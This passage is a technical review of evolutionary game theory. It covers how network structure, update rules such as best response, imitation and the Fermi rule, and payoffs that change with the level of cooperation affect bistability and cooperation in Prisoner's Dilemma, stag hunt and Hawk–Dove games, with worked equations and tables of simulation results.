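They also recovered Ohtsuki and Nowak's full equation, but only by truncating the calculation where it reproduces the pair approximation. Their comparison with other methods is a better test. For four neighbours, b = 2, c = 1 and a selection intensity of 1/300, the equation agreed closely with a numerical solution of the approximate master equation and with 1,000 simulations of 100,000 agents, while a mean-field equation was clearly inaccurate.

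This supports the equation for pairwise comparison, and therefore the prediction that birth–death updating never favours cooperators. It doesn't test the b/c > k rule, which needs death–birth updating. Takiguchi and Hasegawa expect their method to work for that rule too, but did not do the calculation.

Agents in real networks rarely all have the same number of neighbours. Ohtsuki and Nowak report that the b/c > k rule also held in earlier simulations of networks where this number varies, with k as the average, although they could not prove it. Cassese derived an equation for networks made up of large communities with few links between them. Agents within a community have the same number of neighbours, but this number can differ between communities. The correction is the average of the communities' corrections. With communities of three, four and five neighbours per agent and b/c = 10/3,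 cooperators won under death–birth updating when the average number of neighbours was below 10/3. Close to that value, cooperators and defectors sometimes coexisted.

### Simulations with strong selection

Selection in agent-based models is often strong, and many use lattices full of short loops. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez simulated these conditions in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008), using games with R = 1 and P = 0. They varied S from −1 to 1 and T from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05, and ran each of the 1,681 resulting games 100 times with 10,000 agents. The networks were lattices with four, six or eight neighbours, random networks with the same numbers of neighbours, and small-world networks, which are lattices with a few links rewired at random. Most runs started with 50% cooperators.

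| Update rule | Stag hunts | Prisoner's Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator rule (copy a random neighbour who earns more, with probability proportional to the difference) | Much more cooperation on lattices with six or eight neighbours | Almost no effect |
| Moran rule (copy a neighbour or keep own strategy, in proportion to payoff) | Somewhat more cooperation on the same lattices | Almost no effect |
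| Unconditional imitation | Almost full cooperation on the same lattices | Clearly more cooperation |

Roca and colleagues found that structure helped cooperation in stag hunts under every update rule they tried, but made a large difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma only under unconditional imitation. They therefore rejected Christoph Hauert's earlier claim that the benefit in the Prisoner's Dilemma hardly depends on the update rule. Hauert's simulations stopped after 48 steps on a 51 × 51 lattice of agents. Roca and colleagues found that populations of about this size need well over 1,000 steps to settle, and ran theirs for 10,000.

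The weak effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma agrees with the graph equation. Even under death–birth updating, the equation's most favourable rule for cooperation, a network where each node has eight neighbours leaves all-defect as the only attracting state if S is below −0.14 and T is above 1.14. These conditions cover 73% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas on the plane. The paper attributes this result to imitation because it swaps the labels of the two formulas. The simulations are therefore compatible with the b/c > k rule, which favours cooperation only where the benefit b is large relative to the cost c.

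In Hawk–Dove games, where the two strategies coexist, lattices reduced cooperation under the replicator rule and increased it under unconditional imitation, which explains why earlier studies had reported opposite results. By contrast, updating agents one at a time instead of all at once rarely mattered. The main exception was a small group of Hawk–Dove games under unconditional imitation, close to the case that Huberman and Glance had criticised.

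Roca and colleagues also found that, under the Fermi rule, results on the lattice moved closer to those for a well-mixed population as selection weakened. This is consistent with the graph equation, whose corrections are modest when agents have eight neighbours.

### Small groups and moving boundaries

In one stag hunt, with S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, the well-mixed threshold is 65% cooperators. A population that starts with 50% cooperators would therefore end in all-defect if it were well mixed, but it ended in all-cooperate on a lattice with eight neighbours and the replicator rule.

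Each agent's payoff depends on the share of cooperators among its neighbours, which varies from place to place in a random start. Cooperators with few cooperating neighbours soon disappeared. Those with more cooperating neighbours earned more than the defectors around them, so the defectors copied them, and compact groups of cooperators formed and spread until they filled the lattice.

Triangles in the network help this process. If an agent copies a cooperator and the two share neighbours, the new cooperator probably already has other cooperators next to it. The lattice with four neighbours has no triangles, and its results were similar to those on random networks. The small-world networks kept most of their triangles and reached almost the same final states as the lattices, but sooner.

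Under unconditional imitation, we can work out when a boundary advances. On a lattice with eight neighbours, a cooperator on a straight boundary has five cooperating neighbours and three defecting ones, and earns 5 + 3S. The defector facing it earns 3T. The boundary therefore advances if

T − S < 5/3

This condition holds for 94% of the stag hunts on the plane and 22% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. More random update rules roughen the boundary and make the advance less reliable.

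The condition does not depend on the starting share of cooperators. Roca and colleagues found that the line between full cooperation and full defection stayed in the same place whether cooperators started at one third, one half or two thirds of the population. With eight neighbours, a 2 × 3 block of cooperators is enough to start a growing group, and a random start with one third cooperators contains about 27 such blocks among 10,000 agents. On a large lattice, unconditional imitation can therefore make the outcome of a bistable game depend almost entirely on the payoffs.

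Under the replicator rule, a higher starting share of cooperators moved the line between cooperation and defection in favour of cooperation, as in a well-mixed population. For every starting share tested, there was more cooperation on the lattice than in the well-mixed population. The stag hunts remained bistable, but the basin of all-cooperate was larger.

### Best response and the pull of one half

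In *Promotion of cooperation on networks* (2009), Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez repeated the simulations with best response, letting each agent revise its strategy with probability 0.1 per step. They also added scale-free networks, in which a few agents have very many links.

When half the agents started as cooperators, lattices, random networks and scale-free networks all gave practically the same results as a well-mixed population. This is probably because each agent initially interacts with roughly equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, so stag hunts with a threshold below one half move towards cooperation on every type of network, and those with a higher threshold move towards defection.

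At other starting shares, the network affected the outcome. When one third of agents started as cooperators, populations on lattices ended in all-cooperate across about twice as large a region of stag hunts as well-mixed populations did. On lattices with four or six neighbours, the results were indistinguishable from those for a start of one half. When two thirds started as cooperators, populations on lattices cooperated less than well-mixed ones. Random and scale-free networks shifted the outcome in the same directions, but by less.

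The explanation again lies at the boundaries between groups. In one of their examples, S = −0.6 and T = 0.2, so cooperating is the best response if more than 43% of an agent's neighbours cooperate. The table shows what agents do at two kinds of boundary on a lattice where each agent has eight neighbours.

| Position | Cooperating neighbours | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Defector at a straight boundary | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | Defect |
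| Cooperator at a straight boundary | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | Cooperate |
| Defector at a kink in the boundary | 4 of 8 (50%) | Cooperate |

A straight boundary is therefore stable, but a kink moves along it as defectors switch to cooperation one after another. An agent at a kink has equal numbers of cooperating and defecting neighbors, so cooperation advances if the threshold is below one half and retreats if it is above. In the example, cooperators started at one third of the population, below the well-mixed threshold of 43%, and took over the whole lattice.

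Some runs with eight neighbours got stuck in a mixture because all their boundaries had become stable. These runs became rarer as the lattice grew, and Roca and colleagues expect them to disappear on an infinite one. On a very large lattice, best response would then lead to the risk-dominant end state from any starting fraction of cooperators not too close to 0 or 1. Birth–death updating also favours that end state by moving the threshold away from one half, but the shift is gradual, and both end states can remain attracting.

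Roca and colleagues argue that people in economic settings may behave more like best responders than imitators, in which case the type of network may matter less than models of imitation suggest.

### When timing matters without a network

Update timing can determine the outcome even if everyone meets everyone else. In *Distinguishing the opponents in the prisoner dilemma in well-mixed populations*, Wardil and da Silva (2010) let each agent choose separately whether to cooperate with or defect against each opponent. The payoff is 1 for mutual cooperation, b > 1 for defecting against a cooperator, a tiny amount for mutual defection, and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

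After each round, an agent compares its total payoff with that of a random opponent. If the opponent's payoff was higher, the agent may copy the action that the opponent used against it. The agent then uses this action in the game that currently gives it the lowest payoff.

This rule protects mutual cooperation. An agent can copy defection only from an opponent who is defecting against it, so at least one of its games must have a lower payoff than mutual cooperation. The agent uses the copied defection in such a game, which also ends the exploitation if it was cooperating with a defector. Wardil and da Silva call this implicit punishment because the agent gives up no payoff to do it.

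Agents started with an even chance of cooperating in each game, so both players cooperated in about 25% of the games. When agents revised their choices one at a time, cooperation settled near 25%, because the initial cases of mutual cooperation survived and nearly all the other games ended in mutual defection. When all agents revised at once, the population ended in full cooperation.

The difference comes from pairs stuck in mutual defection. If one agent switches to cooperation alone, its partner exploits it, and it soon switches back. Under synchronous updating, both can switch in the same step. The rule never destroys mutual cooperation, so cooperating pairs accumulate until every pair cooperates.

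Synchronous updating led to a single end state, and one-at-a-time updating preserved the initial share of mutual cooperation, so neither version is bistable. For example, if agents began with a 90% chance of cooperating in each game, at least 81% of the games would remain cooperative. The final level of cooperation rises smoothly with the starting level, with no threshold.

Whether a simulation shows the difference depends on population size. Two agents rarely choose their shared game in the same step, and the more games each has to choose from, the less often they do. Wardil and da Silva simulated 40 and 100 agents and found that even under synchronous updating, cooperation first fell to about 25%, then rose very slowly. The larger the population, the later the rise began. In a large population, a simulation of ordinary length would show about 25% cooperation under both kinds of updating,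 although synchronous updating eventually leads to all-cooperate.

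## Payoffs that change with the level of cooperation

Players' behaviour can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a bistable game by changing the payoffs, just as a network can by changing who meets whom. If cooperation restores a fishery or makes an online forum more pleasant, the payoffs when 80% of players cooperate differ from those when 20% do.

As an example, let R = 1 and P = 0 throughout. When nobody cooperates, the other payoffs are T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. When everybody cooperates, they are T = 0.5 and S = 0.5, so cooperating pays whatever the other player does. In between, the payoffs are a weighted average of the two games, and the weight on the second game is the current share of cooperators, ρ. Then T = 1.5 − ρ and S = ρ − 0.5, and the advantage of cooperating is

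ρ(R − T) + (1 − ρ)(S − P) = ρ(ρ − 0.5) + (1 − ρ)(ρ − 0.5) = ρ − 0.5

| Share of cooperators | T | S | Current game | Advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 | −0.5 | Prisoner's Dilemma | −0.5 |
| 25% | 1.25 | −0.25 | Prisoner's Dilemma | −0.25 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | Borderline | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.25 | Harmony game | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | Harmony game | 0.5 |

A large population that starts with fewer than half cooperators ends in all-defect, and one that starts with more than half ends in all-cooperate. The share of cooperators changes exactly as it would in a stag hunt with fixed payoffs of R = 1, T = 0.5, P = 0 and S = −0.5, but the agents never play a stag hunt. At any one moment, one strategy dominates, so measuring the payoffs just once would not reveal the threshold.

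A population that starts below the threshold can still end in all-cooperate by chance, but this is less likely in larger populations. Under the Fermi rule with w = 1, a population that starts with 45% cooperators ends in all-cooperate in 27% of runs with 100 agents, 5% with 1,000 and fewer than one in a million with 10,000.

### Mixing any two games

Quetti, Civilini and colleagues (2025), in *Chimera games emerging from coevolutionary dynamics with endogenous feedbacks*, studied this kind of feedback for any pair of games with R = 1 and P = 0. They describe each game by two numbers. One is g = T − R, the gain from defecting against a cooperator. The other is r = P − S, the loss from cooperating with a defector. With subscript 1 for the game at full defection and 2 for the game at full cooperation, the advantage of cooperating is

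−r₁ + (2r₁ − r₂ − g₁)ρ + (g₁ − g₂ + r₂ − r₁)ρ²

In the example, g₁ and r₁ are 0.5 and g₂ and r₂ are −0.5, so the squared term disappears and ρ − 0.5 remains.

The advantage is −r₁ at ρ = 0 and −g₂ at ρ = 1, so all-defect attracts if r₁ is positive, and all-cooperate attracts if g₂ is negative. When both conditions hold, the advantage is negative at one end and positive at the other, and because it is quadratic, it crosses zero exactly once in between. The values of g₁ and r₂ affect where this threshold lies but not whether it exists.

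Quetti and colleagues plot the outcomes on a square with g on one axis and r on the other, each from −1 to 1. Its quadrants are the Prisoner's Dilemma, the stag hunt, the Hawk–Dove game (which they call the snowdrift game) and the Harmony game. They fix the second game at one corner and vary the first across the whole square.

| Game at full cooperation | If P > S at full defection | If S > P at full defection |
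|---|---|---|
| Harmony game | All-defect or all-cooperate | All-cooperate |
| Stag hunt | All-defect or all-cooperate | All-cooperate, in some cases also a stable mixture |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | All-defect | Stable mixture |
| Hawk–Dove game | All-defect, in some cases also a stable mixture | Stable mixture |

In the third row, feedback can stabilise a mixture that would be unstable under fixed payoffs. For example, if T = 0.1 and S = 0.7 at full defection, and T = 2 and S = −1 at full cooperation, the population settles at 44% cooperators, where T is about 0.94 and S about −0.05. If the payoffs were fixed at those values, the game would be a stag hunt with a threshold of 44%, and the population would move away from that share. With feedback, any rise in cooperation makes defecting more profitable, which brings the share back down. Quetti and colleagues call such cases chimera games. If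 the payoffs respond to the share of cooperators with a delay of more than about 3.4 time units, the population keeps oscillating instead of settling at this mixture.

They also let the payoffs respond nonlinearly by giving the second game a weight of ρ^λ. In the opening example, the advantage becomes ρ^λ − 0.5. The threshold rises to 71% for λ = 2, when payoffs improve only after cooperation is common, and falls to 25% for λ = 0.5.

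A threshold of one half can also result from a model's assumptions. *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (Chen, Zhang and Li, 2026) assumes that full defection swaps the payoffs of cooperators and defectors. The advantage of cooperating is then 2x − 1 times its value in the fully cooperative environment, where x is the share of cooperators. If cooperators always have the higher payoff in that environment, the threshold is exactly one half, whatever the size of the payoffs.

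### The same starting game, different end states

Quetti and colleagues tested their equations on 2,500 agents. In each round, one randomly chosen agent compares itself with another. Both agents play four random opponents, and the first copies the second with the Fermi probability, calculated from their total payoffs with w = 1. The program then recalculates the share of cooperators and the payoffs for the next round.

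The simulations ended in the states the equations predicted. For the ρ − 0.5 example, this procedure would leave the outcome substantially uncertain over only about 3% of the range of starting shares, so it could locate a threshold quite precisely. But the published runs use only three starting shares for each pair of games, enough to show two end states but not to measure the boundary between them.

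While describing the simulations, they remark that populations can start with the same payoffs and still behave very differently. Here is an example that is not from their paper. Two populations start with R = 1, T = 1.5, S = 0.15 and P = 0, and both move towards T = 0 and S = 1 as cooperation spreads.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 10% | 25% |
| T and S at the start | 1.5 and 0.15 | 1.5 and 0.15 |
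| T and S at full defection | 1.67 and 0.06 | 2 and −0.13 |
| End state | All-cooperate | All-defect |

If the starting payoffs stayed fixed, this would be a Hawk–Dove game, and both populations would settle at 23% cooperators. Population A starts below 23%, so cooperators increase, which improves the payoffs for cooperating and leads to a further increase. Population B starts slightly above 23%, so cooperators decrease, and its game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma as they do. Population B's threshold is about 27%, just above where it started. The starting payoffs determine only the first step, and later steps depend on how the payoffs change.

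### Groups of three

In these models, everyone faces the same payoffs at any given time. In models with game transitions, which Su, McAvoy and colleagues developed in *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (2019), the payoffs in each relationship depend on what its own members do.

Chen, Wu and Guan (2025), in *Higher-order evolutionary dynamics with game transitions*, combined this with three-player encounters. A fraction δ of the links in their network join three agents, and the rest join two. A link is in a good state if it has at least two cooperators. Otherwise it is in a damaged state, where a defector gains e less from a cooperator. Cooperating costs c = 0.1, and the benefit from cooperating opponents is b = 1.1. The payoffs in a group of three are as follows.

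| The two opponents | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | b − c | b |
| One cooperates | 0.5 + a/4 | 0.5 − a/4 − e |
| Neither cooperates | −c | 0 |

The number a sets how well cooperation pays when the opponents are split. A defector in a pair always damages the link, so it gets b − e from a cooperator. A lone defector in a group of three does not, because the other two members keep the link in the good state. If x is the share of cooperators, the average advantage of cooperating is

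(1 − δ)(ex − c) + δ[(2e + a)x(1 − x) − cx² − c(1 − x)²]

At x = 0 this equals −c, so all-defect is always an attractor. At x = 1 it equals e(1 − δ) − c, so all-cooperate is an attractor only if e(1 − δ) exceeds c. Otherwise, all-defect may be the only end state, or a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors may be a second one. The next table, calculated from the equation for a = 0.2 and e = 0.4, shows the change from one kind of bistability to the other.

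| Share of links that join three agents | Threshold share of cooperators | End state above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | All-cooperate |
| 50% | 14% | All-cooperate |
| 90% | 10% | 94% cooperators |
| 100% | 9% | 91% cooperators |

Three-player links make it easier for cooperation to take hold but harder to eliminate the last defectors. They can also prevent cooperation from surviving. With a = −0.4 and e = 0.2, if every link joins two agents, cooperators take over whenever they start as more than half of the population. Once more than half of the links join three agents, all-defect is the only end state.

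Chen, Wu and Guan ran 300 simulations for each setting, with 5,000 agents, an average of 15 links per agent and random starting shares. The results mostly agree with the equation for small e. For e = 0.8 and a = 0.2, the all-defect state disappears in the simulations when three-player links are common, although it always attracts in the equation. Chen, Wu and Guan attribute this difference to occasional copying of worse strategies and to clusters of cooperators.

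The payoffs suggest why clusters matter so much here. Suppose every agent belongs to 15 groups of three. A defector that shares one group with a lone cooperator and otherwise meets only defectors earns 0.5 − 0.05 − 0.8 = −0.35, less than the 0 it would earn with no cooperators in its groups. A cooperator with one other cooperator in each of two groups earns 2 × 0.55 − 13 × 0.1 = −0.2, more than that defector, although 28 of its 30 partners defect. The equation does not capture this local advantage because it compares cooperators with the average defector.

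The simulations also include rare mutation, and some runs stayed near one state for a long time before jumping to the other. Chen, Wu and Guan left out runs that had not settled between steps 15,000 and 20,000, so their plots show where the stable states are but not how often populations switch between them.

### Feedback on each link

Betz, Fu and Masuda (2026), in *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback*, compared a mean-field equation, a pair approximation and simulations of the same model. Each link in their network is either depleted or rich, and its state sets the payoffs for the two agents it joins.

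| State of the link | R | S | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Rich | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Cooperation always yields a higher payoff than defection on a depleted link and a lower one on a rich link. At each step, with probability ω, the links of a randomly chosen agent update their states. Otherwise, a randomly chosen agent compares its average payoff with a neighbour's and applies the Fermi rule with a selection intensity of 5.

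| Agents on the link | Chance that a depleted link becomes rich | Chance that a rich link becomes depleted | Long-run share of time depleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 0.8 | 0.3 | 27% |
| One of each | 0.4 | 0.5 | 56% |
| Two defectors | 0.3 | 0.7 | 70% |

Cooperation thus creates the conditions that favour defection, but this need not produce a mixture. If links adjust much faster than strategies, each pairing has a stable average payoff: R = 3.55, T = 3.44, P = 0.60 and S = 0.56. These payoffs define a stag hunt with a threshold of 31% cooperators. A lone defector among cooperators does worse than they do, by 0.10, because its links are depleted more often and defecting on a depleted link yields only 3. A lone cooperator among defectors is at a disadvantage of 0.04.

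Betz and colleagues set ω to 0.7 and ran ten simulations from each of ten starting shares of cooperators, ranging from 1% to 90%.

| Network | Mean-field equation | Pair approximation | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph, 1,000 agents | Bistable | Bistable | Bistable |
| Random graph, ten neighbours, 10,000 agents | Bistable | Cooperation rises from every start | Cooperation rises from every start |
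| Random graph, four neighbours, 10,000 agents | Bistable | Intermediate cooperation | Intermediate cooperation, reached more slowly |
| Square lattice, 10,000 agents | Bistable | Intermediate cooperation | Weaker agreement with the pair approximation |

On the complete graph, where everyone is linked to everyone else, all three methods lead to all-defect from starts of 20% or less and to all-cooperate from 40% or more. They disagree only at 30%, where the simulated runs varied widely. Some of this variation is unavoidable, because the mean-field equations for equal payoffs put the unstable balance point at about 22% cooperators, and with 1,000 agents chance decides the outcome in a zone roughly 10 percentage points wide. If all the links also start rich, the equations predict that cooperation will fall from 30% to about 21% before the links have adjusted, very close to the balance point.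 When ten runs end in different states, their average describes none of them, so no deterministic curve could match it.

The slower approach on the random graph with four neighbours needs a different explanation, because such a graph has few of the short loops to which Betz and colleagues attribute the poorer match on the square lattice. Other correlations between agents who are not direct neighbours may delay the change.

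### Why the mean-field equation fails with ten neighbours

In the mean-field equation, a rare cooperator meets only defectors and earns 0.56 to their 0.60, so cooperation dies out. On a network, however, even rare cooperators tend to cluster. The table gives average payoffs, with ten neighbours and fast-changing links, for a cooperator and for a defector whose only cooperating neighbour is that cooperator.

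| Cooperators among the cooperator's ten neighbours | Cooperator's payoff | Neighbouring defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.88 |

An isolated cooperator does worse than in the mean-field equation, because the defector next to it benefits from exploiting it. A cooperator with two cooperating neighbours does clearly better than the defector next to it.

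Under weak selection, clustering does not remove the bistability. Among a rare cooperator's neighbours, 11% cooperate, and Ohtsuki and Nowak's correction for pairwise comparison lowers the threshold only from 31% to about 26%. Strong selection changes the clustering itself, because isolated cooperators soon switch to defection, while those with two or more cooperating neighbours usually convert the defectors around them. With these payoffs and a selection intensity of 5, a pair calculation shows that about 19% of a rare cooperator's neighbours cooperate. At that level, rare cooperators increase, so all-defect is no longer an attractor.

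With four neighbours, the all-cooperate state is also unstable. A lone defector earns 3.44. Each of its neighbours loses a quarter of its cooperative partners and earns only 2.80, whereas with ten neighbours it would earn 3.25. Defectors can therefore spread when rare, as cooperators can, so the population becomes a mixture of the two.

The mean-field equation is accurate on some sparse networks. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026) finds bistability in games that mix groups of two and three, and its simulations stay close to the mean-field prediction when all agents belong to the same number of groups. When that number varies, cooperation does better than predicted. *Evolutionary network games* (2014) reports a similar failure for coordination games on networks with very unequal numbers of neighbours. The all-defect state disappears as these networks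 grow. A simple mean-field equation does not predict this, but one that groups agents by their number of neighbours does. The prediction for the model of Betz and colleagues is especially fragile because it depends on a payoff difference of 0.04.

### What a set of starting shares can rule out

With ten neighbours, the lowest starting share of cooperators that Betz and colleagues tried was 1%, or 100 of 10,000 agents. Cooperation rose from there, which is good evidence against a threshold near the predicted 31% but does not rule out one at 0.5%. The cooperators always started in random positions, so these runs did not test other arrangements.

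Adding more random starting points is an inefficient way to find a small basin of attraction. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (Schultz, Menck and colleagues, 2016) analyses how well random starting points measure a basin's size. The number needed to find a basin is inversely proportional to its size, so finding one that covers 0.5% of all starting points takes about 200 random starts on average. Starting at very low shares is far more efficient when the basin is likely to lie there.

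As with Axelrod's five runs, agreement among ten runs from one start doesn't prove that every run would end the same way. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, but the usual standard error formula gives zero. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* (2016) corrects for this by adding one imaginary run that counts as half a success, which turns ten out of ten into 10.5 out of 11, or 95%.

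In the pair calculation for fast-changing links, cooperators tend to increase even when they are vanishingly rare. A threshold below the lowest starting share of cooperators is therefore unlikely, although the calculation is itself an approximation.

Runs from a single starting share can also make a system look bistable when it isn't. When Betz and colleagues slowed the links to ω = 0.05 on the complete graph, the mean-field equation predicted endless swings between nearly full cooperation and nearly full defection. Under their invasion conditions, all-cooperate and all-defect are both unstable at this setting. Yet all ten simulated populations, which started with 50% cooperators, got stuck in one of these two states within one cycle, because the swings brought one strategy so close to extinction that chance eliminated it.
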